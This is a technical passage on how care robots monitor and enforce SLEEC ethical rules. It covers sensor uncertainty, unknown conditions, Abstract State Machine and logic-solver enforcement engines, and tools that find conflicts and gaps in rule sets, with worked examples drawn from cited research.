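Rare conditions cause trouble of another sort. Imagine a distress detector with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches nine in ten cases of real distress, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly stays silent for 95% of calm patients. Suppose that 1% of its readings come from someone who really is distressed. In 10,000 readings there are 100 real cases, of which it catches 90. There are also 9,900 readings of calm patients, and it raises a false alarm in 495 of them. The share of alarms that are real is

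90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase this only to 17%, while raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would increase it to 48%. For rare conditions, developers therefore gain far more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few cases.

Frequent checking makes a false alarm more likely. If the robot checks a calm patient once a minute through a half-hour lunch, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The real figure would be lower because successive readings of the same face are similar. False alarms do little harm in S6, since on the nested reading distress matters only once a patient wants something outside her diet. At worst, she gets an approved dish she didn't need. But if the same detector summoned a nurse each time, the staff would soon learn to ignore it.

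### Inferring what the monitor did not see

In the literature on norm monitoring, a norm is a rule that obliges or forbids an action. In their survey of this literature, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith distinguish research that assumes monitors make errors from research that assumes monitors are accurate but can observe only part of what happens. For example, a camera can accurately record what is in front of it while recording nothing that happens behind it.

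Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, work out what an accurate monitor can infer about actions it missed. In their example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids a robot to enter an office occupied by another. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. The robots start in offices A, D and E and all move at once, but the monitor sees only the one leaving A. A moment later, a camera records the robot that started in E leaving A. That robot must have moved from E to A in between, and A was occupied when it set off, so it broke the norm. The robot in D could have moved only to A or E, which were both occupied, so it also broke the norm, though the monitor can't tell which office it entered. A monitor that used only the observed moves would have found neither violation.

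Criado and Such call a violation "identified" if the monitor determines which action broke the norm, and "discovered" if it determines only that some action did. They tested the idea in simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots moving at random. The percentages are shares of all violations.

| Corridors with cameras | Found from observed moves alone | Identified by inference | Also discovered |
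|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

These figures come from an approximate method that considers each unseen robot separately. A full search tries every combination of moves the unseen robots could have made, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. In buildings small enough for the full search to finish, with at most ten offices and five robots, the two methods did about equally well. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, for instance, the full search found 68% of violations and the approximate method found 67%, while using observed moves alone found 32%. In more complicated random settings, with many norms and actions that depended on each other, the full search did about 18% better on average.

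The inferences work because the simulated robots have so few options. They move only along corridors, every action has a known effect, and nothing else changes the world. Patients and visitors have far more options, so a care robot could draw far fewer conclusions of this kind. It could still infer, for example, that somebody closed a door if it left the door open and later finds it closed.

Criado and Such's method of assigning verdicts carries over more directly. A single sighting of the required action shows that someone fulfilled an obligation, but the monitor can report a violation only if it saw everything that everyone did. For prohibitions, one sighting of the forbidden action proves a violation, and only complete observation proves compliance. In all other cases the verdict is "unknown". As published, S2 tests whether the patient "has already been encouraged", without specifying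 by whom. The robot can keep a complete record of its own encouragement. If a nurse's encouragement also counts, the robot can confirm any it sees, but can almost never be sure that none occurred.

### Fitting the rule to the sensor

If the monitor can't check a norm, another option is to change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a road with a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. Cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, but the speed camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor can therefore detect that a car at 80 is breaking the limit. For any slower car it returns "undefined", because the same reading fits a driver at 60, who complies, and a driver at 70, who doesn't.

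Alechina and colleagues replace the norm with "don't drive faster than 70", which the camera can check in every case. This misses the drivers at 70, but it never penalises anyone at 60. For any prohibition, the method looks for the broadest description that the sensors can check and that covers only forbidden behaviour. For an obligation, it looks for the narrowest checkable description that covers every way of complying, so "drive at 60" becomes "drive at 60 or 70". They prove that no other checkable norm catches more of the original violations without false accusations. The computation needed to find the replacement norm can grow exponentially with the size of the norms.

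A policy of avoiding false accusations makes sense for motorists who face a fine, but it could do harm in a care robot, where the conditions in the rules mostly decide whether somebody gets help. Under that policy, a robot following S5 would alert the nurse only when the sensor data prove a risk of hypoglycaemia, and patients whose readings were merely worrying would get a reminder about lunch. The centre would want a broad version of the condition in S5, covering every patient who might be at risk, but a narrow version of authorisation in S3, so that the robot shares data only with people it has identified for certain. Alechina and colleagues define both versions for any condition, but someone still has to choose between them for each rule, based on which mistake is worse.

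### When the answer is "unknown"

As implemented on the care robot, SLEEC rules cannot treat a condition as "undefined". The runtime model declares a condition such as "the user is exercising" as a Boolean, and the r_SLEEC template has branches only for true and false. If it is unknown whether a condition holds, the software must still set it to one of those two values.

When a fact is missing from the record, a monitor usually treats it as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) identifies this as a standard assumption in runtime verification. Its example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and must not abort the mission unless there is gamma radiation. Suppose the rover finds gamma radiation at the second barrel and correctly heads back for decontamination, but the monitor can't distinguish gamma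 from other radiation and so never receives that fact. A conventional monitor would conclude that there was no gamma radiation and report a violation.

Ferrando and Malvone store each fact in two versions, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If neither is present, the fact is unknown, and the monitor doesn't report a violation by the rover. The monitor also has extra verdicts for runs in which missing information means it can never determine whether the rover followed the rule, or can only ever reach one of the two answers. They prove that any definite verdict from this monitor matches the one a monitor with complete information would reach.

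When a rule's conditions can only be true or false, the way programmers phrase them can change what the robot does when information is missing, and this can't be seen from the rule's text. S3 has the robot share data unless the patient did not grant consent or the person is unauthorised. Suppose the software stores these as "consent granted" and "person unauthorised", and both are false until something changes them. If the consent record is missing, the robot refuses to share. But if consent is recorded and the robot can't identify the visitor, "person unauthorised" stays false and the visitor gets the data.

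The assistive robot ALMI had a more dangerous version of this problem. Its rule about a person on the floor forbade calling emergency support if she did not assent, so the robot would never call for help for someone who was unconscious. A formal check of the rule set exposed this. The repair added a condition for whether the person responds. The robot asks "Are you okay?" and uses its perception software to look for a response, and the ban applies only to someone who responds and does not assent. The rule now uses two Booleans to distinguish three answers (yes, no and silence). However, the ALMI paper's later description of how the robot enforces the repaired rule omits the response condition. It has the software block the call "unless humanAssents holds", which would again prevent the robot from calling for help for an unconscious person.

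An unknown condition doesn't matter if the obligation is the same whether the condition is true or false. The software can check this by computing the obligation both ways. For example, a visitor might ask for a patient's readings. If the patient has refused consent, the robot must refuse whoever the visitor is, so it has no reason to identify him. If she has consented, the answer depends on who he is, so the robot needs to find out. With *k* unknown conditions there are 2ᵏ combinations to try, which is very little computation for a rule with two or three exceptions.

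### The cost of finding out

The most direct remedy is to ask the person. Dennis and Fisher argue that a robot may have to find out what a person wants, and how strongly, before it can judge whether to intervene. In their example, a home-support robot checks that a smoker knows the risks and, if he does, lets him smoke. Asking respects the person and often settles conditions that no sensor can. But it interrupts people, takes time, and fails with the patients whose state matters most. For example, a robot cannot ask a patient whether she is in REM sleep without waking her. People also give answers just to end the conversation. A patient who hears the same question about the door every morning may start agreeing for that reason.

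A cautious default adds no work at run time, but developers have to find one, and often no value is cautious for every rule. S2 requires that the user is not exercising, while S2a requires that she is. If the camera loses sight of the patient and the software assumes she isn't exercising, the robot may encourage someone who is already working hard, and S2a won't apply if she complains that she is tired. If the software assumes she is exercising, S2 won't apply to a patient who has stopped because of pain. Refusing to share data is the obvious default for S3, but it would deny urgently needed readings to a physician the robot doesn't recognise.

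Probabilities avoid the all-or-nothing choice. Say the monitor puts the probability of hypoglycaemia at *p*, and the centre rates a missed case as *M* and an unnecessary nurse visit as *F*. Alerting the nurse does less expected harm than staying silent if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a wasted visit, the robot should alert the nurse once the probability passes 1/21, or about 5%. By the same reasoning, a detector can be well worth having even if only 15% of its alarms are right. The threshold can go in the condition processor, so the rule doesn't have to change. However, the method needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 15% of the cases rated at 15% turn out to be real, and a detector calibrated on one group of patients may not be calibrated on another. The method also turns an ethical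 judgement into a number, 20, that the lawyer who reviews S5 wouldn't see, because the rule contains only the phrase "at risk of hypoglycaemia".

More sensing would shrink the problem but reduce patients' privacy. The ALMI paper notes that merely having a camera on a robot raises privacy issues for the user and for bystanders. Enforcing the rules can intrude further. To apply the curtain rule, which protects an undressed person from being seen through the window, the robot has to look at her and establish that she is undressed. Identifying unauthorised visitors by their faces means analysing the face of everyone who asks, including people who never agreed to it. Even the smartwatch data, which are meant only for the robot, may have to leave it. A centre that ran the monitor on an external workstation, as De Sanctis and colleagues did in their main experiments, would be sending its patients'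 glucose readings across the network, partly to enforce a rule about who may see them.

A robot can limit its sensing by checking a condition only when a rule depends on it. In S6, for instance, the distress detector could stay off until a patient wants something outside her diet. But the robot has to keep sensing for the conditions that start a rule, because it can't notice that a patient has stopped exercising unless it was already watching her.

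## Computing which obligations apply

Once the monitor has set every condition to true or false, the enforcer works out what the rules require. This is a small calculation for the care robot, whose nine rules contain only 23 clauses, counting base rules and exceptions. De Sanctis and colleagues use an Abstract State Machine, while other researchers use logic solvers or logic programs. Given the same facts and the same reading of "unless", these methods should yield the same obligations, but they differ in speed, in how well their results can be explained and in which rules they can express.

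### What an Abstract State Machine is

An Abstract State Machine (ASM) describes a computation as a series of states, each consisting of functions and their current values. In the care robot's model, the function `userExercising` takes no arguments and is either true or false. The function `outObligation` takes one of the robot's capabilities, such as alerting the nurse, and is true if the robot must now use it. The machine moves to its next state by applying guarded updates, which have the form "if this condition holds, give this function that value".

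In each step, the machine evaluates all the conditions in the current state, collects the resulting updates and applies them simultaneously. For example, the updates x := y and y := x swap the two values if they belong to the same step. An ordinary program that ran them one after the other would leave both variables with the original value of y. The order of the ethical rules therefore makes no difference, and no rule can change another rule's conditions halfway through a step. However, two rules can impose conflicting obligations at the same time, so developers have to check for such conflicts separately.

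ASMETA is a set of tools for writing, checking and running abstract state machines (ASMs), and SLEEC@run.time uses its simulator as the engine. De Sanctis and colleagues chose ASMs mainly because they are executable, so the checked model can run without a second translation that could introduce new mistakes.

### Inside one step

The model has three kinds of functions. Monitored functions are inputs, which the model reads but never writes. Out functions are its results. Controlled functions hold internal values that the model can carry from one step to the next.

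Each rule is a call to the r_SLEEC template, which receives pairs of conditions and obligations. For rule S2, the pairs are:

| Condition | Obligation paired with it |
|---|---|
| `isTrainingTime(timeOfDay) and not userExercising` | Show the next exercise, after 1 minute |
| `fewerExerciseRepetitions` | Encourage the patient |
| `userEncouraged` | Ask her on the tablet |
| `userPhysicalIssues` | Announce that the session is suspended, and alert the nurse |

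The template follows the nested reading, so it produces at most one of the four obligations. The chosen obligation is a rule that sets `outObligation` to true for the capability concerned. When an obligation has two parts, as in the last row, the model sets both in parallel. "Do nothing" is a rule that updates nothing, so it cannot cancel an obligation from elsewhere in the rule set.

The model treats the scope as an ordinary condition, joined to the base rule's condition with "and", as the first row shows. Because every exception also depends on the base rule's condition, the whole rule stops applying when training time ends. The time of day is a function with a single value, so the model cannot represent one patient training while another is at lunch. A robot that looked after both would need a separate time of day, or a separate copy of the model, for each patient.

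A second output, `outConstraint`, records any time limits on an obligation. For S2 it is "after 1 minute", and for the sleeping patient in S5 it can be "within 5 minutes", with alerting the nurse as the fallback. The model only specifies these limits, and the executor handles the timing. The prototype on the humanoid robot ARI does not implement the limits yet.

The main rule first clears the outputs left over from the previous step and then runs all the SLEEC rules in parallel. The clearing has to come first because an ASM has no valid next state when two updates give the same function different values. If the clearing ran alongside the rules, one update would clear the nurse alert while another set it to true.

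### From a changed condition to an obligation

Five programs take part in a step, and the messages travel as follows:

1. The monitor publishes the updated conditions on a channel called `/conditions`. A message broker, which is a program that passes messages between other programs, delivers them to the enforcer.
2. The enforcer checks whether any condition has changed. If one has, it sends a web request to the `/step` address of the ASMETA simulation server.
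3. The server runs one step of the model and returns the outputs.
4. The enforcer publishes the resulting obligations, with any delays, deadlines and fallbacks, on the `/obligations` channel, where the executor receives them.

The server gets the model beforehand through a separate upload address, so staff can replace the rules while the robot is running, without restarting the enforcer. The server runs the model in less than two milliseconds on average, so most of the delay comes from the programs around it.

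De Sanctis and colleagues report that the executor receives nothing when a step yields no obligation. This reduces the number of messages, but the lack of a message matters when an obligation stops applying.

### Two rules in one step

Suppose a patient stops after seven of her twelve squats, just as a visitor asks the robot for her glucose readings. She has not consented to sharing them, and the visitor has no authorisation. Both changes reach the enforcer in the same update, with these values:

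| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Training time |
| The patient is exercising | False |
| She did too few repetitions | True |
| She has already been encouraged | False |
| She has a physical problem from the exercises | False |
| Somebody asks for her training or medical data | True |
| She granted consent | False |
| The person asking has authorisation | False |
| She asks for food | False |

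The model clears its outputs and evaluates all nine rules:

| Rule | What happens | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | The base condition holds, the first exception holds and the second does not | Encourage her |
| S3 | The base condition and its only exception hold | Do not share the data; explain why |
| S2a | She is not exercising | None |
| S4 | She has not asked for food | None |
| S1, S1a, S1b, S5, S6 | It is neither the start of training nor mealtime | None |

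S3 applies at any time, so the training session makes no difference to it. The enforcer publishes three obligations: encourage the patient, withhold the data and explain the refusal. (De Sanctis and colleagues print the code for S2 but not for S3. The printed code only ever sets an obligation to true, so "do not share" presumably has an entry of its own.)

The robot now has obligations to two people but can speak to only one at a time. The model does not order the obligations, so the executor or the behaviour manager has to determine whom the robot addresses first. The obligation to "explain why" is also the same whether the patient refused consent, the visitor lacks authorisation, or both, so the executor has to check which conditions held to give the visitor a true explanation.

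The output also does not identify the visitor. Conditions such as `userExercising` are single values that do not specify a person. If the patient's physician and a stranger ask for her readings at the same moment, one true-or-false value for "the person has authorisation" cannot be right for both. ASM functions can take arguments, so developers could write an authorisation function that gives a separate value for each person, but the outputs would also need to specify the person.

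### Solvers that test whether an obligation follows

Troquard and colleagues turn each rule into a logical formula, as with the curtain rule earlier. The software then tests whether an obligation follows from these formulas and the facts from the sensors. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for a way to make every part of a formula true, can do this test. To find out whether the robot must open the curtains, the software adds the statement that the robot has no obligation to open them and runs the solver. If the solver finds no way to make everything true, the obligation follows.

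The software has to test each obligation separately, because a single solution can contain obligations that nothing requires. When a dressed user asks for open curtains, every solution to the formula includes the obligation to open them. Some solutions also include an obligation to keep them closed, because an "if ... then" statement doesn't limit what else may be true. Troquard and colleagues check for this by giving a solution in which the unwanted obligations are false, which proves that the rule does not impose them.

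*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to this line of work because chained uses of "unless" are ambiguous. If "A unless B" means "A or B", then "A unless B unless C" could mean "A or B or C", or it could mean "A or B, and also A or C", and these are not equivalent. In the curtain example, if the user is undressed but calm, the first reading requires nothing, while the second obliges the robot to open the curtains. The objection is fair for "unless" on its own, but it has little effect on the compiled rules, because Troquard and colleagues attach "in which case" to each exception and specify where the brackets go. For this user, their formula keeps the curtains closed.

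They also prove that determining whether a set of SLEEC rules entails an obligation is, in general, coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that an obligation does not follow, and checking it is quick, but showing that the obligation does follow requires ruling out every counterexample. All known methods for this take exponential time in the worst case. With 30 undetermined statements, there are 2³⁰ combinations of truth values, about a billion.

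The proof shows that SLEEC rules can encode a famously hard puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle consists of many statements of the form "p or q or r", some of them with negations, and asks whether all of them can be true together. The rule

```
IF not p THEN r UNLESS q IN WHICH CASE (nothing)
```

requires r exactly when p and q are both false, which amounts to "p or q or r". A list of such rules can therefore reproduce any instance of the puzzle, even though each condition and each obligation is a single statement or its negation.

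The care robot avoids this difficulty because its monitor supplies a value for every condition. The enforcer then only has to check which clause of each rule holds, and the obligations are plain lists of actions. The puzzle is hard because the same statement can be a condition in one rule and an obligation in another, and because nobody supplies the values in advance.

Troquard and colleagues identify a special case in which computing obligations stays easy even with unknown values. It requires every condition to be a negated statement and every obligation to be a positive one. Renaming can help a rule set qualify, for example by replacing "distressed" with "not calm". But the care robot's rules would not qualify even with renaming, because S2 tests that the patient is not exercising while S2a tests that she is, and no renaming can make both conditions negative.

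The translation also makes the rules longer. Each line of the formula repeats all the conditions above it, so the length grows with the square of the number of clauses. The four conditions in S2 appear a total of 13 times in its formula. In a rule with 20 clauses, conditions would appear 229 times, which is still a trivial amount of text for a computer.

A solver has a harder problem to solve, but it can work with missing facts. If the patient has refused consent, the solver can establish that the robot must withhold her data even if the visitor's authorisation is unknown. The enforcer would have to run the ASM with both possible values for the authorisation and compare the results.

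### Logic programs

In a logic program, developers list facts and rules, and the software derives what follows from them. Troquard and colleagues implement the curtain rule in two such languages, PROLOG and Answer Set Programming (ASP). With the names written out, the two cases in which the robot must open the curtains look like this:

```
open(Y) :- asks(X, Y), dressed(X).
open(Y) :- asks(X, Y), not dressed(X), distressed(X).
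```

The sign `:-` means "if". X stands for any person and Y for anything that opens, so the two lines cover every patient and every window in the building. The ASP program returns a list of everything that holds, including the obligations. Unlike the solver, it derives only what some rule supports, so one run returns all the obligations that apply and no others.

A post office example shows why variables are useful. An automatic scheduler calls people by number, unless someone has agreed to give way to people with a certain disability and a person with that disability who is waiting further back has accepted priority. Ana holds number 3 and gives priority to blind people. Luc holds number 5, is blind and has accepted priority. The program calls Luc and thanks Ana. If Luc had not accepted priority, it would call Ana. Plain propositional logic has no variables, so it would need a separate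 statement for every pair of people who might swap, which means 435 pairs when 30 people are waiting. The visitor and the physician who ask for the same readings pose the same problem on a smaller scale, and a logic program could distinguish their requests.

The PROLOG version also prints reasons. If the user is undressed and calm, the program reports that it can't open the curtains while she is undressed. Programmers wrote that sentence in advance and attached it to the rule, so the explanation is only as accurate as their wording. But it is specific to the clause that applied, unlike a bare "explain why".

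Like a conventional monitor, these languages treat a missing fact as false. The condition `not dressed(X)` holds if the program cannot derive that X is dressed, and Troquard and colleagues represent an undressed user by not stating that she is dressed. A robot whose camera fails would therefore treat everybody as undressed.

Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2024) focus on speed in *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog*, because they expect robots to work out their obligations on board with limited computing resources. They use Datalog, a restricted relative of PROLOG that has variables but cannot build ever larger data structures. A Datalog program therefore always finishes, and for a fixed set of rules its running time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. This suits SLEEC rules, which rarely need more than a few facts about the people nearby.

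| Engine | Speed | Explanation | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM | One pass through the rules when all conditions are known | Developers can reconstruct the active clause from logged conditions | Delays, deadlines and internal memory; needs a value for every condition |
| SAT solver | Exponential in the worst case; one test per obligation | A counterexample when an obligation does not follow | Works with unknown conditions; no variables for people, no time limits in this translation |
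| PROLOG and ASP | Quick for rules like these, though both languages can express far harder problems | Messages that programmers attach to each clause | Variables for people and objects; missing facts count as false |
| Datalog | Polynomial in the number of facts for fixed rules | The chain of facts and rules behind an obligation, if the software records it | Variables, but no nested data structures |

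Speed is no reason to prefer one of these to another when there are only nine rules and one patient. The ASM's advantage is that its outputs can include time limits. The logic programs would work better on a crowded ward, where most conditions are true of only some people.

All of them inherit the limits of SLEEC rules, which can impose an obligation or drop one but cannot state that the robot *may* do something. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses Defeasible Deontic Logic, a richer system with separate operators for what is permitted, obligatory and forbidden. The logic also allows whole rules to be ranked, so an exception does not have to sit inside the rule it overrides. Another operator chains obligations, each compensating for a breach of the one before. A care centre could use it to require the robot to withhold a patient's readings and, if it has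 already disclosed them, to tell her. S3 imposes no obligation once the readings have been disclosed. The closest SLEEC equivalent is OTHERWISE, which covers only missed deadlines.

### What a step does not remember

The visitor gets his refusal and stops asking. "Somebody asks for her data" becomes false, which is a change, so the enforcer runs another step. Here is how the model's output develops from there:

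| Change | Obligations in the new output |
|---|---|
| The patient stops early and the visitor asks | Encourage her; do not share; explain why |
| The visitor's request ends | Encourage her |
| "Already encouraged" becomes true | Ask her on the tablet |
| She starts squatting again | None |

In the second row, a visitor stops talking and the model outputs the obligation to encourage the patient again, although nothing about her has changed. The model clears its outputs before each step and recomputes them all, so any change in its inputs makes it output again every obligation whose conditions still hold. If the executor acts on each message it receives, the patient hears the same encouragement twice.

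The third row is more awkward because the record that the patient has been encouraged is itself a condition, so changing it triggers a step. If the monitor updates the record as soon as the robot finishes speaking, and she hasn't resumed her squats by then, the model immediately requires the robot to ask her on the tablet how she would like to go on, before she has had time to respond. De Sanctis and colleagues meant these exceptions to escalate gradually, but S2 contains no pause between them. The monitor would have to supply one, for example by waiting half a minute before it updates the record.

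The output in the fourth row is empty, so the executor receives nothing. If the tablet question is still on the screen, no message withdraws it, even though the obligation behind it has lapsed.

Delays make these cases worse. A patient who has finished all her squats is due to see the next exercise after a minute's rest. If a nurse asks for data during that minute, the new step yields the same obligation with a fresh one-minute delay. An executor that restarts its timer could postpone the exercise for as long as people keep asking questions, while one that starts a second timer would show the exercise twice. If the patient begins early and the timer isn't cancelled, it will interrupt her in the middle of a squat.

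Each obligation in the model therefore lasts for a single output and reappears as long as its conditions hold. De Sanctis and colleagues do not specify in either of their papers what the robot does with a repeated or lapsed obligation. The documentation that GSSI Robotics provides with the replication package explains how to run the components, but not whether the enforcer or the executor filters out repetitions or cancels tasks whose obligations have lapsed. The answer must be in the software, but a lawyer or nurse cannot learn it by reviewing the rules. The team's main tests compared the robot's tasks with the obligations expected for each set of conditions, rather than checking how an obligation behaves over time.

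In the SLEEC domain-specific language, an obligation stands until the robot fulfils it or the deadline passes, so the robot must still open the curtains for a user who starts changing after her request. In an ASM version of that rule, the obligation would disappear from the output as soon as the monitor registered that she was undressed.

Neither treatment suits every rule. Encouragement should lapse when the patient starts moving again, but a nurse alert for a painful knee should stand even if the pain eases a minute later, because someone should still check the knee. The rule writers would have to mark which obligations end with their conditions and which remain until someone fulfils them. The executor could then compare each new output with the last one, start new obligations, ignore unchanged ones and cancel only those that may lapse. The enforcer would also have to send a message when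 the output is empty for this to work.

ASMs could hold the necessary memory in their controlled functions. Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) partly address this need in *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems using Abstract State Machines* with an "unless ... until" clause, which suspends a rule temporarily. For example, if a patient asked for silence until the end of the session, S2a would stay suspended until then. The clause only controls when a rule applies, so the robot would still need a separate rule for when to stop an encouragement it has already begun.

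## Conflicts, gaps and changes in the rule set

The enforcer outputs whatever the rules require, even if two rules require opposite things. If no rule covers a situation, it outputs nothing, however serious the situation is. Both problems come from the rules, so better sensors would not fix them.

Such faults are common. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and a doctor, wrote 233 SLEEC rules. Software that checked the rules found 40 faults, about one for every six rules.

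### Kinds of fault

Rules conflict if a situation can arise in which the robot cannot follow all of them. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the door of an overheated room, while another requires it to close the door for a patient who cares about privacy. Kolyakov and colleagues call a conflict "vacuous" if triggering a rule always leads to a violation, and "situational" if this happens only in some circumstances.

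A rule is redundant if removing it would not allow the robot to do anything new. If one rule requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, another that requires a call within five minutes is redundant. This is harmless while the rules stay the same, but if somebody extends the two-minute deadline to ten, the robot will still have to call within five.

A rule set is insufficient if the robot can follow every rule and still do something its authors wanted to prevent. The care robot's rule S3 applies only when somebody asks for a patient's data. None of the nine rules stops the robot from reading the patient's glucose level aloud, unasked, in front of visitors.

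A rule set is over-restrictive if it prevents the robot from doing something it is meant to do. The original rules for the assistive robot ALMI were over-restrictive because they never let it call for help for an unconscious person.

Software can test whether a rule set is insufficient only against harms that somebody has listed. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* cites Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. It also lists as an open problem the need for a formal criterion for when to stop adding rules.

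### A smoke alarm after a fall

Two of ALMI's rules concern emergency calls. Rule R2 requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Rule R3 requires a call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but if the person does not assent, it forbids calling for four minutes. (The ALMI paper's discussion of the conflict gives the ban as three minutes, but its table of rules gives four.)

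Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so the robot may not call until minute 4 has passed. If a smoke alarm goes off at minute *a*, R2 requires a call between *a* and *a* + 2. The robot can follow both rules only if this window extends beyond minute 4, that is, if *a* is greater than 2.

| Smoke alarm | R2 requires a call between | Times that satisfy both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute before the fall | −1 and 1 | Only before the fall |
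| Minute 0 | 0 and 2 | None |
| Minute 1 | 1 and 3 | None |
| Minute 2 | 2 and 4 | None |
| Minute 3 | 3 and 5 | After 4, up to 5 |
| Minute 5 | 5 and 7 | Any time in the window |

If the alarm comes in the first two minutes after the fall, the robot therefore breaks a rule whatever it does. If the alarm comes shortly before the fall, the robot can comply by calling at once. But if it waits, as R2 allows, the fall may happen before it calls, and calling is then forbidden.

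The ALMI paper repairs the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. If the alarm and the fall coincide, the robot can then call between minutes 1 and 2. The conflict can still occur if the robot delays its call and the user falls a minute and a half after the alarm and refuses help. The deadline for the fire call passes half a minute after the fall, while the shortened ban is still in force. A robot that always calls immediately after an alarm avoids this.

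The repair also weakens the user's refusal. After one minute, R3 no longer forbids the call, so the robot could override her wishes even if there is no fire. A narrower repair would keep the four-minute ban and make an exception for smoke alarms. The ALMI paper describes a similar exception at run time, where the software that blocks the call lets it through if a higher-priority trigger applies, such as a smoke alarm.

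The conflict arises partly because the robot has only one capability for calling emergency support, even though a person who refuses an ambulance has not refused the fire brigade. If the developers gave the robot a separate call for each service, R3 could forbid calling an ambulance without affecting calls to the fire brigade.

### How software finds the faults

SLEEC-TK, the toolkit introduced in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (2024), checks pairs of rules for conflicts and redundancy. It translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a language that defines processes by the sequences of events they allow. An event called "tock" marks each unit of time. The toolkit combines the two processes so that only events allowed by both can happen, and a program called a model checker searches the possible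 sequences. If one rule's deadline arrives while the other rule still blocks the required action, nothing further can happen, and the model checker reports a deadlock.

The checker's output can be hard to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example in which one rule requires an emergency call within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The checker returns a list of events containing a detected fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of tocks. A lawyer who helped to write the rules would struggle to see from this list how they conflict.

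Their tool gives the list, the rules and a description of the robot to a large language model, which explains the conflict in ordinary language and suggests repairs. They tried it with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules. Without the language model, each group repaired two in that time. With it, both groups repaired all four, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. The average time per repair fell from 12.5 minutes to 4.7.

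Both groups used the language model first and then worked without it on a different rule set, so practice should have favoured the unaided attempt, though tiredness may have counted against it. Two groups is also a very small sample. A repair counted as successful once the checker found no more faults, so a group could succeed by deleting one of the conflicting rules, which is one of the repairs the tool can suggest.

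Checking pairs can miss conflicts among three or more rules. Suppose a centre has these:

- If a patient is asleep at mealtime, wake her within five minutes, or else alert the nurse.
- Do not wake patients during quiet hour.
- Do not alert the nurse while the staff are handing over to the next shift.

The robot can follow any two of the three rules, but it cannot follow all three for a patient who sleeps through lunch if the handover takes place during quiet hour.

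LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set at once. It translates the rules into a logical formula about events and times, and a solver searches for a course of events that makes the formula true. The authors of the rules can also list harms to prevent and functions that the robot must keep. Each kind of fault then corresponds to a different search:

| Fault | What the solver searches for | Result that reveals the fault |
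|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Events that trigger the rule without breaking any rule | It finds none |
| Situational conflict | A situation that triggers the rule and leaves no way to follow every rule | It finds one |
| Redundancy | Events that break this rule but follow all the others | It finds none |
| Insufficiency | A listed harm that occurs although the robot follows every rule | It finds one |
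| Over-restrictiveness | A way to perform a required function while following every rule | It finds none |

When the solver finds no solution, the people who wrote the rules need to know which rules are responsible. In *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects*, Feng, Marsso and Chechik (2024) have the solver record each step of its proof. Their software traces these steps back to the parts of the rules that the proof used. For ALMI's unconscious user, the proof would use R3 and the fact that an unconscious person cannot assent, but not the rule about mealtimes, so the diagnosis could omit that rule.

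When the solver did find an example, the first version of LEGOS-SLEEC printed too much detail. It listed every measure, such as whether the user assents, for every moment, and the case studies had an average of 25 measures. Kolyakov and colleagues changed it to show only the measures that the conflicting rules mention, which removed more than 80% of the values.

They then had a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolve one conflict with the old version and another with the new one. All four were faster with the new version, which also completes partly typed rules. But on the ALMI conflict, the doctor was faster with the old version than the engineer and the philosopher were with the new one. People differed so much in speed that the experiment cannot show how much the tool itself helps.

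The tool helps less with insufficiency. It lists existing rules that involve the same events as the harm, so that authors can decide whether to tighten one or write another. The list was helpful when it contained three rules, but a list of nine was not much better than reading the whole set.

### Opening and closing the same door

The care robot's Abstract State Machine goes through different checks. One, called model review, looks for steps that would give the same function two different values, and for parts of the model that never run. But opening and closing a door are separate entries in the model's output, and nothing in the machine's logic prevents both from being true. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore add an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state:

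*not (the robot must open the door and the robot must close the door)*

At design time, the simulator can run the model on randomly chosen conditions and report any state that breaks the invariant. Random runs can miss rare combinations of conditions. If a conflict arises only when ten independent true-or-false conditions all have particular values, each random step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, and a thousand steps would miss it about 38% of the time.

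People also have to identify every incompatible pair of capabilities, and a robot with 20 capabilities has 190 pairs to consider. Because an invariant tests one state at a time, it would miss a conflict between a new obligation and a ban from three minutes earlier, unless the model still outputs the ban.

None of the nine printed rules requires the robot to open a door, so for now the invariant mainly protects against rules that somebody might add later.

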